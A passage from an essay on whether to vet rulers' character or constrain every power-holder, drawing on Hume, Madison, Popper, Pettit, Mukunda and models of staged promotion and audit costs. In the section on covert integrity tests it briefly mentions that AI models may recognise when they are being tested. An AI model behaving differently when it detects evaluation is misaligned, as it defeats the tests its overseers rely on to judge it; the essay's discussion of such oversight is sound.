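Another reply under Harris's post recommends combining several measures whose errors are unrelated. In the example, adding a second, independent test as good as the first would leave four bad people among 733, or about 0.5%. Independence is hard to get, though, because someone who can charm an interviewer can probably charm the referees too.

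Althaus and Baumann worry that if someone did invent an accurate test, governments might use it to brand their opponents as psychopaths. It might also be unfair to reject people for a trait they can't change when they have done nothing wrong. They answer that employers already select for partly innate traits such as intelligence, and that people accept intrusive checks for very high-stakes jobs, such as those that require a top-secret security clearance. This answer seems reasonable for a few hundred posts, but it is weaker for elected office, where a government that controls the test could decide who may run against it.

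### Watching people use power

None of these measures solves the original problem, which is that a person's character may not show until they have power. The usual reply is that almost everyone has had some power over somebody. A candidate for president may have run a company, commanded soldiers or raised children. Examiners can look at how the candidate treated the people under them, as Plutarch did with Sulla's early career.

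Past conduct is probably the best evidence available, but how people behave with a little power may not show how they would behave with a lot. Observers can also misread even a long record. Althaus and Baumann quote President Truman saying he thought Stalin would stand by his agreements, even though Stalin had by then ruled for about two decades and killed enormous numbers of people. They caution that Truman may have said it for diplomatic reasons.

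Examiners can also simulate power by giving a candidate a realistic chance to cheat and seeing what happens. Some police forces do this with covert integrity tests, as one of the replies to Harris describes. An officer might find a wallet full of cash without knowing that colleagues put it there. The test works only while the officer can't tell it from ordinary work, and AI developers similarly worry that models may recognise when they are being tested. Staging enough realistic situations that people can't tell which ones are tests would cost a lot. It also gets harder as the post gets more powerful, since nobody can secretly simulate a presidency for a candidate.

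Staged empowerment tests people by giving them small amounts of real power. A bank might let a new manager approve loans of up to $10,000, check a year of decisions, and then raise the limit. This gives the bank direct evidence of how the manager uses power, and the low limit keeps losses from early mistakes small.

But a dishonest manager may behave well in the early stages in order to reach the later ones. Suppose that anyone caught stealing loses the job for good, that the manager expects to be caught, and that he values a gain at the next stage at a fraction *δ* of the same gain today. If each stage offers *r* times as much to steal as the stage before, he waits whenever

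$$\delta r > 1$$

With *δ* at 0.5 and stages that grow tenfold, the thief waits, because even after discounting, the next stage is worth five times as much to him as the current one. If each stage is only 1.5 times as large as the last, he does better to steal immediately, and the bank finds out while the sums are small. A more patient thief, with *δ* at 0.9, waits in both cases. Small steps therefore expose impatient people but let patient ones through, and Althaus and Baumann consider patient, strategic people the most dangerous. At the top stage, the patient thief no longer has a reason to delay stealing, because there are no more promotions to wait for.

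Staged empowerment combines vetting with continuous constraint. Somebody has to limit what the manager can do at each stage, watch what he does, and be able to refuse the next increase. Harris's proposal also moves toward continuous constraint, since it includes screening people again before promotions and during performance reviews, as well as when they first apply.

### Filters that take decades

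Long careers can work like staged empowerment even when nobody designed them that way. An army promotes its future generals one rank at a time, and each promotion is a chance to stop someone. The political scientist Gautam Mukunda built a theory of leadership on this idea in his 2011 doctoral thesis, *The paths of glory*. He argues that organisations usually filter candidates so thoroughly that the finalists are nearly interchangeable and it matters little who wins. Unfiltered leaders, who reach the top without long evaluation, can differ greatly from the alternatives, so they should turn up more often among both the best and the worst leaders.

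He tested this on historians' rankings of American presidents and found strong support for the prediction that unfiltered presidents vary more. He told Boise State Public Radio (2012) that 19 of the 40 presidents he studied counted as unfiltered, compared with at most three British prime ministers since 1832. Lincoln was unfiltered, and so was his successor, Andrew Johnson, who helped undo the progress of Black Americans after the Civil War.

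Forty presidents is a small sample, and historians rank them on overall performance, not on whether they abused power. Crises could also explain part of the pattern, since voters may be readier to pick an outsider in a crisis, and a crisis gives any president more chance to do very well or very badly. In Fortune's *Does experience really count for leaders* (2012), a reviewer of Mukunda's later book *Indispensable* calls the theory intriguing but says the book doesn't clearly answer the large questions it opens with.

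If Mukunda is right, thorough vetting removes exceptionally good leaders along with exceptionally bad ones, a drawback that the worked example leaves out. That may be worth accepting for an office whose holder could start a nuclear war, but not for a small company that will fail unless someone tries something new. He also argues that an unfiltered leader has a very large effect only when the constraints on the leader are weak. So a country with strong checks can more safely take a chance on an outsider, though the same checks would limit a great one.

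Mukunda's theory also supports long observation over interviews. He says in *Picking Presidents* that narcissists and other people with dark traits make a better first impression than they deserve, and that colleagues tire of them over time. A one-day assessment could therefore favour such people.

But interchangeable leaders aren't necessarily good. James Buchanan, whom most historians consider the worst American president, was by Mukunda's account the second most thoroughly filtered person ever elected to the office. The nomination process had reliably picked the kind of man that the people running it wanted. The Democratic Party required two-thirds of its delegates to agree on a nominee, so nobody could win the nomination without the South, and Southern leaders refused anyone who opposed slavery. Buchanan had spent his career giving the South what it wanted. As president he backed the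 pro-slavery side in Kansas, and when Southern states began to secede, he declared that he had no power to stop them.

### Candidates who fail and get in anyway

An accurate test helps only if it keeps the people who fail it from taking power. Althaus and Baumann point out that many people suspected early on that Hitler, Mao and Stalin were malevolent. Without objective evidence, others could dismiss the accusation as slander, and accusers risked reprisals. Althaus and Baumann think a trusted test would have turned private suspicion into common knowledge and made it harder for such men to rise. This might work in a country where parties and voters respect the result. But they admit that some voters may want a somewhat malevolent leader, and that psychopathic or narcissistic traits can benefit a company or party, for example in negotiations. A dictator who takes power by winning a civil war,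 as Sulla did, doesn't have to pass a test.

Even a democracy may only narrowly exclude a candidate. In 1944, Democratic Party leaders expected President Roosevelt to die during his next term and wanted to replace his vice president, Henry Wallace, whom they thought too sympathetic to the Soviet Union. The convention delegates liked Wallace. According to Mukunda, a supporter was one step from the podium, about to nominate him, when party leaders shut down the convention by claiming a fire code violation. They spent the night pressing delegates to choose Harry Truman instead.

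Republican leaders wanted Theodore Roosevelt out of the governorship of New York, so they made him vice president, a post in which they thought he could do no harm. An assassin then killed President McKinley, and Roosevelt became president. Mukunda thinks he was one of the great presidents. Andrew Johnson, one of the worst, also became president after an assassination, having been chosen as Lincoln's running mate to attract Democratic voters.

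## The argument for constraining every power-holder

Theodore Roosevelt and Andrew Johnson both became president, although the politicians who put them on the ticket had not chosen them for that job. Congress and the courts could still check them, because such limits apply to whoever holds the office. A constraint can therefore work even when nobody has judged the holder's character correctly, or at all.

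### Supposing every man a knave

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a classic statement of the argument in his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. He reports a maxim of political writers that whoever designs a constitution should assume that every man is a knave, someone who acts only from private interest. The designer must therefore arrange offices so that even a greedy and ambitious holder gains by serving the public. Otherwise, these writers argued, citizens have no security except their rulers' goodwill, which amounts to no security at all. Alexander Hamilton later took the maxim from Hume's essay.

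Hume did not believe that most people are knaves. He found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics, which is false in fact", and explained it by how people behave in groups. Someone who behaves badly alone risks his honour, but a party member can count on his own side's approval for anything that helps the party, and soon learns to ignore the other side's objections. A senate also does what most of its members want, so once self-interest sways the majority, the whole body acts as if it had no honest members.

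The point about voting depends on how common self-interest is. If each of 101 senators independently has a 60% chance of putting private interest first, a selfish majority forms about 98% of the time. At 40%, one forms only about 2% of the time, so the senate is more trustworthy than a senator picked at random. Hume doesn't consider this case because he assumes that self-interest always sways the majority. But his remarks about parties make that assumption more plausible, because party members don't decide independently.

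Another defence of the maxim, which doesn't depend on any claim about groups, is that harm grows disproportionately as conduct gets worse, so a designer should plan for the worst case and not the average one. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) describe this defence, though they criticise strict constitutions. For example, suppose the harm an official does is the square of what he steals. If ten officials steal 2 each, the total harm is 40. If nine steal nothing and one steals 20, the average theft is still 2, but the harm is 400.

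### Rival offices and removable rulers

Assuming that everyone is a knave raises the question of who will restrain them, since the restrainers may be knaves too. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison proposed that office-holders restrain each other. He wanted each branch of government to have the legal means to resist the others, and its members to have personal motives to use them. A senator who enjoys his own power would then resist a president who tries to take it. Madison considered elections the main control on government but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He wanted the members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment or pay. He expected the legislature to dominate in a republic, so he proposed splitting it into two houses chosen in different ways.

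Madison relaxed the rule about appointments for judges. Judges need special qualifications, so he gave priority to the best method of choosing them, and he thought permanent tenure would soon end any feeling of dependence on whoever had appointed them. Permanent tenure also means that voters and politicians can do little to a judge after the appointment, so vetting matters most for offices like this, where later sanctions are weakest.

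In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argues that political theory should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He blames Plato for making it ask "Who should rule?" instead. People answer "the best" or "the wisest" and move on to how to find them. Popper thinks they are assuming, without saying so, that whoever has power can do nearly anything with it.

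Popper suspected that rulers had rarely been better than average, morally or intellectually, but his argument depends only on the weaker premise that governments aren't always good or wise. He wanted people to try to get the best rulers while preparing for the worst, and he thought it mad to rely entirely on the faint hope of finding excellent ones.

Four decades later, Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, framed the problem as how to get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He mentioned ostracism, by which the Athenians could banish a man purely as a precaution, without trying him or regarding him as guilty. This was hard on the man, but nobody had to settle what his character was or whether it had changed.

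Constraints are useful whether power reveals character or corrupts it. If power reveals character, some bad candidates will pass any test given beforehand, and constraints limit what they can do in office. The same constraints limit good candidates who pass the test but become corrupt later, as some will if power corrupts. For example, an auditor can find missing money without knowing whether the treasurer was dishonest before taking the job.

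This is a strong argument for being able to constrain people, but it doesn't yet show that every power-holder should be constrained, because constraints have drawbacks.

### When a constraint is worth its cost

Suppose a bad office-holder causes a loss *L* each year, and a constraint prevents a share *e* of that loss at a yearly cost of *c* per office. If a share *q* of the holders are bad, the constraint pays when

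$$q \times e \times L > c$$

Let *L* be 100, *e* be 0.7 and *c* be 3. Constraining holders is then worthwhile if more than about 4.3% of them are bad. In the earlier screening example, 10% of the unscreened applicants were bad, so constraining them would save 7 at a cost of 3. Only 2.4% of those who had just passed the test were bad, so constraining them would save 1.7 at the same cost. On these figures, a government should not constrain newly vetted officials.

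That advice soon stops applying if officials change. If 3% of sound holders go bad each year and stay in office, as assumed earlier, the share of bad holders passes 4.3% after about eight months. The table shows the expected yearly loss per office under each policy, including the cost of the constraint but not of the test.

| Policy | At the start | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.0 | 17.9 |
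| Vetting only | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| Constraint only | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Both | 3.7 | 6.3 |

Vetting alone is the cheapest policy at first, but before the end of the second year, even constraint alone does better.

So the case for constraint can depend on how fast holders drift. If only 0.3% of sound holders went bad each year, the constraint would take about six and a half years to become worthwhile, which is longer than many terms of office. Someone who wants to exempt vetted officials from checks can therefore accept that power corrupts, as long as they show that it does so slowly.

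The size of the possible loss matters just as much. If a bad holder could cause a yearly loss of 1,000, a constraint costing 3 would be worthwhile whenever more than 0.43% of holders were bad, and the share is well above that even among freshly vetted holders. The case for constraining holders of very powerful posts therefore holds even without drift, provided the constraint works as well and costs as little as it does in a minor post. Critics dispute both conditions.

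### Lost discretion

Besides the cost of the auditor's salary, a constraint takes time and freedom to act away from good officials, and some useful decisions never get made. If this lost discretion adds another 5 per office to the cost, the constraint is worthwhile only when more than 11.4% of holders are bad, and no longer worthwhile even for the unscreened applicants.

How much discretion officials lose depends on the constraint. A ban takes an option away from good and bad officials alike, while an audit or the threat of dismissal leaves the option open and makes the official answer for the choice later. Even then, a nervous official may avoid sensible risks.

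The arrangement of the checks also matters. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks nobody should live at another's mercy, wants power spread across many bodies, but he doesn't think spreading it further is always better. *A republican dispersion of powers* (2020) compares Australia with the United States, which both have two elected houses, a written constitution, judicial review and a federation of states. In Australia, the party or coalition in government writes nearly all the laws. The courts, independent agencies, the opposition and the public act like editors, who can object and press for changes. In the United States, any member of Congress can try to write a law, and other members can change it completely before it leaves Congress. This makes laws hard to pass or repeal. Pettit prefers the Australian system, in which officials can act but face many critics.

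Popper had another reason to want someone clearly in charge. He thought voters should treat election day as a day of judgement on the government, which they can't do if no party was fully responsible for what happened. He opposed proportional representation partly because it tends to produce coalitions, in which parties can blame each other and a leader who loses votes may stay in office by finding a new partner. Madison's division of power makes abuse harder by requiring several bodies to agree, but voters may also not know which of them to punish when things go wrong.

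### Treating people as knaves

Constraints might also make people worse. Frey (1997) argues in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* that laws based on distrust risk destroying citizens' and politicians' goodwill towards the state. He thinks a constitution must be strict enough to deter people from exploiting it but should basically convey trust. He would let citizens overturn their representatives' decisions by referendum and pass laws that their representatives oppose, instead of relying on checks such as a two-house legislature and the separation of powers.

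Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design which Promote Compliance*, reviews several ways this could happen, drawing largely on Pettit. A library reader doesn't normally calculate the odds of getting away with stealing a book, but a new reward or punishment can make people start calculating. A worker who faces a heavy penalty for lateness keeps watching the clock, and may begin to notice when he could slip away unseen. Tough controls can also make honest people think that others are cheating, and so feel foolish for complying. People who find that everyone regards them as villains may start to behave that way.

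These effects matter because no official is watched all the time. Someone who behaves well only from fear of punishment will cheat whenever he expects to get away with it. Tena-Sánchez adds that severe penalties may discourage honest people from entering a field, while very high rewards may attract dishonest ones. Those vetting applicants would then have a worse pool to choose from.

Falk and Kosfeld tested the effect of control in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One participant, the agent, had 120 points and chose how many to give to another, the principal, who received two points for each one given. The principal could either require a minimum or leave the agent free to choose. When the principal could require 10 points, agents gave an average of 17.5 if the principal did so and 23 if not. When the possible minimum was 5, they gave 12 if it was imposed and about 25 if not. When it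 was 20, imposing it no longer clearly reduced the principal's earnings.

These agents became less generous, but they didn't steal and had no power over the principal, so the experiment is better evidence that control reduces goodwill than that it makes officials corrupt. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the minimum than when their own principal chose to impose it. They seem to have resented their principal's distrust more than the limit itself. This supports applying constraints to everyone in an office, because a rule that covers every treasurer doesn't imply distrust of any particular one.

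Even if constraints do turn some people bad, they may still be worthwhile, because those people are under constraint too. Suppose a constraint raises the bad share from *q* to *q* + *k*. It pays when

$$qeL - k(1-e)L > c$$

With the original figures and an unscreened pool, the constraint would do more harm than good only if it turned more than 13 in every 100 holders bad. If it prevented half the loss instead of 70%, that threshold would fall to 4 in 100. The objection is stronger against a weak constraint because it prevents little of the bad behaviour it provokes.

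Bohnet and Frey's model of contracts shows a related pattern, in which people keep agreements when enforcement is strong or weak, but not when it is in between. The model predicts that weak enforcement makes people more trustworthy and medium enforcement makes them less so, and their laboratory experiment supported this prediction. This may be because people with little legal protection choose their partners carefully, which rewards a good reputation, while moderate protection makes them less careful but leaves cheating profitable. A government that adds a few half-hearted checks to a system that relied on trust might therefore make things worse.

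### Screens before sanctions

Pettit proposes designing institutions mainly for people who are reasonably willing to comply. A *deviant-centred* design sets rewards and punishments high enough to control even the most selfish person, so everyone else faces much stronger incentives than they need. A *complier-centred* design assumes that most people are willing to follow the rules but could be corrupted. Tena-Sánchez sets out the three principles of complier-centred design.

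The designer should look for screens before turning to sanctions. A screen removes unsuitable people or options in advance, or adds useful ones. For instance, lawyers can have a potential juror removed if he has an interest in the outcome of the case, so that no one has to watch him and threaten him with penalties during the trial. Removing him implies only that he would have had a strong incentive to behave badly, not that he would have done so. Other screens add options, such as a way for people to complain or permission for a court to take expert advice.

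Any sanctions should avoid insulting the people they apply to and, if possible, show some confidence in them. Harsh penalties remain available for people who keep breaking the rules. Tena-Sánchez illustrates this with a system that Ayres and Braithwaite designed for regulating businesses. The regulator begins with persuasion, moves to tougher measures only after milder ones have failed, and revokes the company's licence as a last resort.

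Pettit's screens overlap with vetting but are often easier to carry out. Records can show whether a juror is the defendant's brother, but a candidate can hide cruelty or greed. Screening for conflicts of interest also works on either view of power, because it removes a temptation without anyone having to predict who would give in to it. Screening for character faces all the difficulties of detection, and it may also insult people. An honest official might mind a lie detector test more than an annual audit.

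Gradual sanctions are less suitable when the first offence could be a disaster. A regulator can safely start by talking to a factory owner who keeps poor records, but persuasion comes too late once a general has used his troops to seize the capital. Posts like the general's need strong limits from the first day, and the best way to avoid insulting anyone is probably to apply the same limits to every holder.

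### Who constrains the constrainers

An auditor can take bribes, and so can the official who audits the auditor. If everyone who constrains others needs someone above them to constrain them, the chain never ends. If it ends with someone nobody constrains, that person has to be trustworthy, so we are relying on vetting again.

Madison avoids the endless series by having power-holders constrain each other. Congress and the president can each check the other, so neither needs a perfect guardian above it. In Pettit's more elaborate version, different bodies make the laws and judge cases, two houses share the work of legislating, and governments hand some tasks to independent agencies such as electoral commissions and inspectorates. Citizens vote in elections and referendums and challenge the government in the courts, the media and the streets. Republican writers in Pettit's tradition thought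 these arrangements would survive only if citizens were vigilant enough to use them.

A circle of checks works badly if its members cooperate. Suppose three bodies can each stop an abuse, and each has a 20% chance of failing to. If they fail independently, all three fail 0.8% of the time. If one party controls all three and they always fail together, all three fail 20% of the time. Madison expected a politician's ambition to make him defend the powers of his office. But as Hume pointed out, people will go to great lengths for a party. A senator may gain more by helping a president of his own party than by defending the Senate.

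It therefore still matters who does the constraining. Pettit notes that the government or legislature usually appoints the members of independent agencies, and that how independent they really are depends on how far the government can resist their judgements. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* compares institutions to fortresses, which have to be "well designed and manned". Popper also doubted that institutions could be relied on to pick future leaders. But choosing an honest inspector is probably easier than choosing an honest ruler, since the inspector's job is narrower and carries less power, so dishonest people gain less by pretending to be suited to it.

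### A holder who can remove the constraint

A powerful enough ruler may abolish the checks. Hume thought the House of Commons of his day was in a position to do this. It controlled the money the king needed to govern, the royal veto had become little more than a formality, and the House of Lords couldn't resist the Commons without the Crown's support. By making each grant of money conditional, the Commons could have taken the king's powers one at a time. Hume says Cicero or Tacitus would have predicted that it would.

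Hume argued that the House of Commons didn't make itself supreme because the Crown had many offices to give away, and most members stood to gain more from these. He thought this, with the help of the honest members, was enough to preserve the constitution. He admitted that opponents called this influence corruption and dependence, but he thought a mixed government needed some of it, though he didn't defend outright bribery. He also saw that the check was unsteady, because the same royal powers could be too great in one king's hands and too small in another's.

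Popper gives a more general reason why dismantling the checks is hard. Even a tyrant depends on his secret police and his hangmen, and has to make concessions to keep them. This gives them some power over him, but they may want the same things he does, as Sulla's soldiers did when they marched on Rome. Many constitutions also require two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes for major changes, but Popper observes that a large enough majority could still end democracy under such rules. He concedes that no method of avoiding tyranny is foolproof.

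The danger that a holder will dismantle the constraint also affects the cost calculation. Suppose one bad holder in ten can escape the constraint entirely and causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. The average loss from a bad holder is then 190, of which the constraint prevents 63. It stops 70% of the harm done by ordinary offenders but only a third of the total. Stricter audits would not reduce the losses caused by holders who escape. To reduce those, a government would have to give the office less power to begin with or keep such people from getting it.

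## Why a perfectly vetted ruler may still be objectionable

Suppose a government had a test for rulers that never made a mistake, and that nobody who passed it ever changed for the worse. The share of bad power-holders would then be zero, and constraints would prevent no losses. Any constraint that imposed a burden would therefore be a waste under a calculation that weighs losses prevented against burdens imposed.

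Republican political philosophers (the name refers to the Roman republic, not the American party) would still object to giving this ruler unchecked power. They hold that people who live under someone's unchecked power are unfree, however well he treats them.

### The kindly master

The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Pettit explains in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) that Roman republicans already thought this slave unfree. The slave does what he wants only because his master allows it. Pettit sees the same relationship between a wife and a husband with legal powers she lacks, and between a worker and an employer who can fire him at will. The husband or employer may even wish he didn't have the power.

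Pettit reaches this view by comparing three accounts of a free choice. For Thomas Hobbes, an obstacle makes a choice unfree only if it stops someone from doing what he prefers. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that on such a view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Berlin therefore required every option to be open, including those the person does not want. Pettit adds that nobody else should have the power to close an option at will. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) quotes him as saying that nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful".

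*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) defines a person as free in a choice to the extent that nobody has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it voluntarily. Interfering includes blocking an option, penalising it, threatening the person or deceiving him. Someone with this ability dominates the other person, whether or not he uses it.

An example from Simpson shows why control matters. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and asks her not to return it until 24 hours after he asks for it. She doesn't dominate him if she makes him wait because he told her to, but she does if her reason is that she thinks drinking is bad for him, even though the cabinet stays locked for just as long.

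### What vetting leaves unchanged

Let *w* be the chance that a ruler wants to interfere with someone, and *s* the chance that he succeeds if he wants to. The chance of interference is *ws*. Vetting lowers *w*, while a constraint mainly lowers *s*.

| | *w* | *s* | Chance of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly vetted, unchecked ruler | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unvetted, checked ruler | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

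Anyone who only wants to avoid interference should choose the vetted ruler. But Lovett and Pettit want people to have protection in case the ruler does want to interfere, however unlikely that is. By their standard, people are much freer under the checked ruler, even though he may occasionally interfere with them.

This reason for constraint applies even when *w* is zero, so it depends on neither the revelation view nor the corruption view. A republican could accept that power never changes anyone and that examiners can judge character perfectly, and still want the ruler under control. Vetting would still be useful because, as Lovett and Pettit agree, people may be better off with a kind master than a cruel one.

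Republican theorists disagree about who must control a power-holder. According to Lovett and Pettit, some think it must be the person subject to the power, directly or indirectly, while others would accept control by that person's allies or by well-designed laws. Pettit wants all the people to share equally in controlling their government.

### A ruler who can't go wrong

Republican theorists often argue that a slave is safe only while his master stays kind. This argument is less persuasive against an incorruptible ruler, whose kindness is certain to last. That leaves Pettit's claim that the master ultimately controls the slave's choices.

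It also matters what keeps the ruler from doing wrong. Simpson reports that Pettit doesn't count a moral conviction as a safeguard, because the ruler could still act against it out of weakness or malice. But he does count an inner obstacle that disables someone, such as a phobia. If a ruler were as unable to hurt people as some people are to touch a spider, he wouldn't dominate anyone. If vetting could identify such a person, it would achieve what republicans want from a constraint. But that person would make a poor ruler, since he couldn't punish criminals or force anyone to pay taxes.

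A kindly master can leave his slave alone, but a ruler has to interfere with people, because every law restricts somebody. William Paley, an eighteenth-century philosopher, thought that an absolute government could be as free as the purest democracy, since the same laws would restrict people equally under either. Pettit disagrees because citizens of a democracy share control over the laws, much as the man with the drinks cabinet controls when his friend returns the key.

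Pettit proposes two tests of whether people have enough protection. Under the "eyeball test", they should be able to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Under the "tough-luck test", people who dislike a law should be able to attribute it to bad luck rather than to a government that is hostile or indifferent to them.

A perfect ruler might pass both tests if everyone knew he was perfect. Nobody would have to fear or flatter him, and people who disliked a law would know that he meant them no harm. Pettit thinks people can have this assurance only if they share control equally. That is plausible for real rulers, whose motives nobody can see, but less plausible if infallible vetting has certified the ruler's motives. The republican objection to a perfect ruler therefore depends mostly on the definition of freedom.

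### Is freedom what the slave lacks?

Many liberals deny that a mere power to interfere makes anyone less free. Simpson describes Matthew Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower everyone but spends his life foraging and meditating. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates his neighbours but denies that he reduces their freedom. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2019) make a related objection to an ideal inspired by republicanism, arguing that if the mere possibility of a constraint makes people unfree, then unfreedom is everywhere.

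Lovett and Pettit reply that republicans do care about probability, since they want people to be as likely as possible to have protection, but don't count a powerful person's goodwill as protection. This won't persuade Kramer, who doubts that the giant's neighbours need protection. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) describes republicans as holding that people are unfree if they face a risk of arbitrary interference. On that wording, it is hard to see how a ruler who poses no risk makes anyone unfree.

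Talisse (2018), in *A Challenge for Republicanism*, observes that the case for the republican idea of freedom rests mostly on a handful of compelling examples. The kindly master may seem objectionable partly for reasons other than the slave's lack of freedom, such as the slave's low status. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real problem is subordination. As Simpson summarises this view, a slave who knew his master would never interfere, and so had no reason to grovel, would still be a subordinate.

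Kolodny doesn't object to every inequality of power. Icardi explains in *Relations of Inferiority* that, on Kolodny's view, a student need not object to being below a teacher, and that factors such as how briefly people interact can "temper" a hierarchy. Very little would temper absolute rule for life. Kolodny's view therefore also seems to provide a reason to limit a perfect ruler, based on equality rather than freedom, though it may be a weaker one. Lovett and Pettit read an earlier article by Kolodny as saying that a firm disposition not to use one's power is enough to prevent subordination.

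Replying to Kolodny in *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) maintains that Roman slaves lacked freedom no matter how much latitude their masters gave them.

Liberals have also argued that their theories already require the protection republicans want. In *Republicanism as critique of liberalism*, Moen (2023) compares Pettit with the liberal philosopher John Rawls. Both want everyone to have the resources and protection to use basic liberties, such as free speech, without depending on anyone's favour. Neither demands that citizens give up their private lives for politics. Pettit asks citizens to be ready to protest abuses they become aware of, but not to look for them. Moen thinks republicans could demand more protection than Rawls only by requiring citizens to watch the government actively.

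In *Eliminating Terms of Confusion*, Moen examines whether the dispute is only about words. For example, two people may disagree about whether a woman lied when she said something false that she believed. If they stop using the word "lie" and describe what she did, they may find that they agree. Moen rewrites Pettit's and Rawls's theories in a similar way and concludes that both theories support the same institutions on the same grounds.

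If Moen is right, republicans have less to add to liberalism than they claim, but more people have reason to object to a perfect ruler. Rawls thought that political liberties, such as the right to vote, strengthen people's sense of their own worth. Subjects of an absolute ruler would lack these liberties, however good he was.

### The people as a master

Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible. To control the government, citizens must be able to act together against it. But they could then act together against any one person, and only their goodwill would prevent it. Since Pettit doesn't count goodwill as protection, everyone is unfree, subject to either the government or the people.

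Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree, because he depends on the masters not changing their minds. He compares the slave to a Dalit, a member of a group once called "untouchable", who takes water from a village well that upper castes also use. Even if every villager had come to reject the caste system, only their convictions would protect the Dalit.

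One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that only a single person or an organised group can dominate anyone. Simpson considers a test suggested by Kolodny, in which we imagine that one person wants to interfere, keep everyone else's wishes the same, and check whether the interference happens. None of the three kind masters could interfere alone, so none of them would dominate the slave. But no citizen can start and win a revolution alone, so by the same test the people couldn't control the government either.

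Another objection to popular control, which Kolodny makes and Simpson endorses, is that an equal share of influence over the government doesn't give any one citizen control if the share is tiny. Someone with one vote among ten million can't decide which laws she lives under. On Simpson's account, Pettit thinks she can't demand a larger share without dominating her fellow citizens.

Lovett and Pettit reply to Simpson that people can't act together just because each of them wants to. They also have to know that the others want to, and to share a plan. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours would succeed if they attacked her together. Even if two of them wanted to, neither would normally know that the other did, and asking would be risky. So they could become able to attack her together, but they aren't yet.

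White customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century might all have known that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the others would support the demand. Lovett and Pettit say that these customers dominated the Black customer even if they left him alone.

Lovett and Pettit argue that citizens in a healthy democracy know others will join them in resisting a government that breaks the constitution, and that civic groups are ready to organise the resistance. But those citizens would probably condemn someone who tried to turn them against a random neighbour. The people can therefore have the power to resist the government without the power to gang up on each individual.

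This is a good answer to the claim that every possible group dominates everyone. It is less reassuring for the slave with three masters, because the masters could easily make a plan. Lovett and Pettit accept that he may have reason to fear them, but they attribute this to the chance that the masters will become able to act together. The jogger's safety also depends partly on her neighbours' character, since a potential attacker has to worry that anyone he asks for help will be horrified. This supports Simpson's conclusion that freedom requires civic virtue. He thinks people with enough self-restraint don't threaten anyone's freedom, which suggests that a perfectly vetted ruler wouldn't either.

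Simpson replied in *Freedom and Trust* (2019). In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (2023), Moen thinks republican freedom may be possible, but that republicans are too vague about how much protection it requires for anyone to say definitely.

### Vetting by the governed

A vetting process could give people some of the control republicans want, depending on who runs it and whether they can repeat it. If the outgoing ruler or a panel of psychologists picks the next ruler, his subjects have no say. If the people choose a ruler for life, they decide who becomes their master but have no control over him afterward. If they can repeat the test and replace him, they have some power over him while he rules.

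Pettit counts choosing officials as one way for people to control a government, along with limiting its powers and challenging its decisions. He values elections because they remind people of their power and encourage them to defend the free speech and information that elections need. He doesn't value them for finding the best candidates, which he thinks they sometimes do very badly. On this view, elections could make people freer even if they predicted conduct in office poorly.

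People also need some control between elections, since a ruler can do a lot of harm in five years. In *Political realism meets civic republicanism*, Pettit (2017) says that citizens should be able to contest decisions as well as vote. But they don't have to choose every official. Pettit prefers that judges and election officials be appointed under rules that make them transparent and accountable, because elected ones might try to please particular voters.

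Simpson points out that Pettit's theory might not require elections. Suppose a government could learn everyone's political preferences accurately from their web searches and social media posts, and turn them into policy while giving each person equal influence. If the public was ready to resist whenever the government ignored the results, people would have the control Pettit wants.

A perfect ruler could govern in this way, and the public might never have to resist him. People would still have to stay informed and organised to keep control over him, and they might sometimes overrule him when he was right. They might also correct him when he was wrong, since even a ruler with perfect motives can make mistakes.

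## Elections, term limits and audits

Nobody can certify a politician as perfect, so voters must pick candidates they know little about and then control officials they rarely see. They do both with the same vote, as Madison intended, but choosing whoever will govern better can conflict with punishing an official for past conduct.

### A threat that voters may not carry out

The political scientist James Fearon examined the conflict in a 1999 book chapter, *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*. Under his definition, a mayor is accountable to voters if it is understood that she must act on their behalf and they have some power to punish or reward her for how she does it.

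In the simplest model of elections as a sanction, all politicians are alike. Voters demand, say, that the mayor repair eight of the town's ten broken roads, and they vote her out if she repairs fewer. Voters lose nothing by replacing her, because the challenger is just like her. They can therefore set the standard at whatever level gets the most work out of her.

Fearon argues that the threat loses credibility once candidates differ. A voter who looks ahead wants the better mayor for the next term, and uses past performance only to judge who that would be. If six repaired roads are enough to show that the current mayor is probably better than the challenger, he will re-elect her, even if he had demanded eight. She can predict this, so she stops at six. The voter can't fix this by resolving to be strict, because on election day he would have to choose the candidate he thinks is worse.

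Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu reply in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability* (2019) that choosing good politicians and punishing bad results lead to the same vote if politicians differ in whether they need incentives. Some governors work hard in any case, and others do so only when it helps them win. A bad result is then evidence that the governor needs incentives, which she won't have in her last term. A voter who cares only about choosing well will therefore vote her out, just as a voter who wanted to punish her would.

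This reply works for honesty and diligence but less well for talent. A brilliant mayor who was lazy for four years may still be a better choice than a dull challenger, and if she knows that, she can be lazy and still expect to be re-elected.

### Discipline makes the test less informative

Disciplining mayors can make it harder to select good ones, even when the same vote would serve both aims. If the threat of losing office makes bad mayors behave like good ones, voters can't tell them apart. Ferraz and Finan explain this in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), using a model by the economist Timothy Besley.

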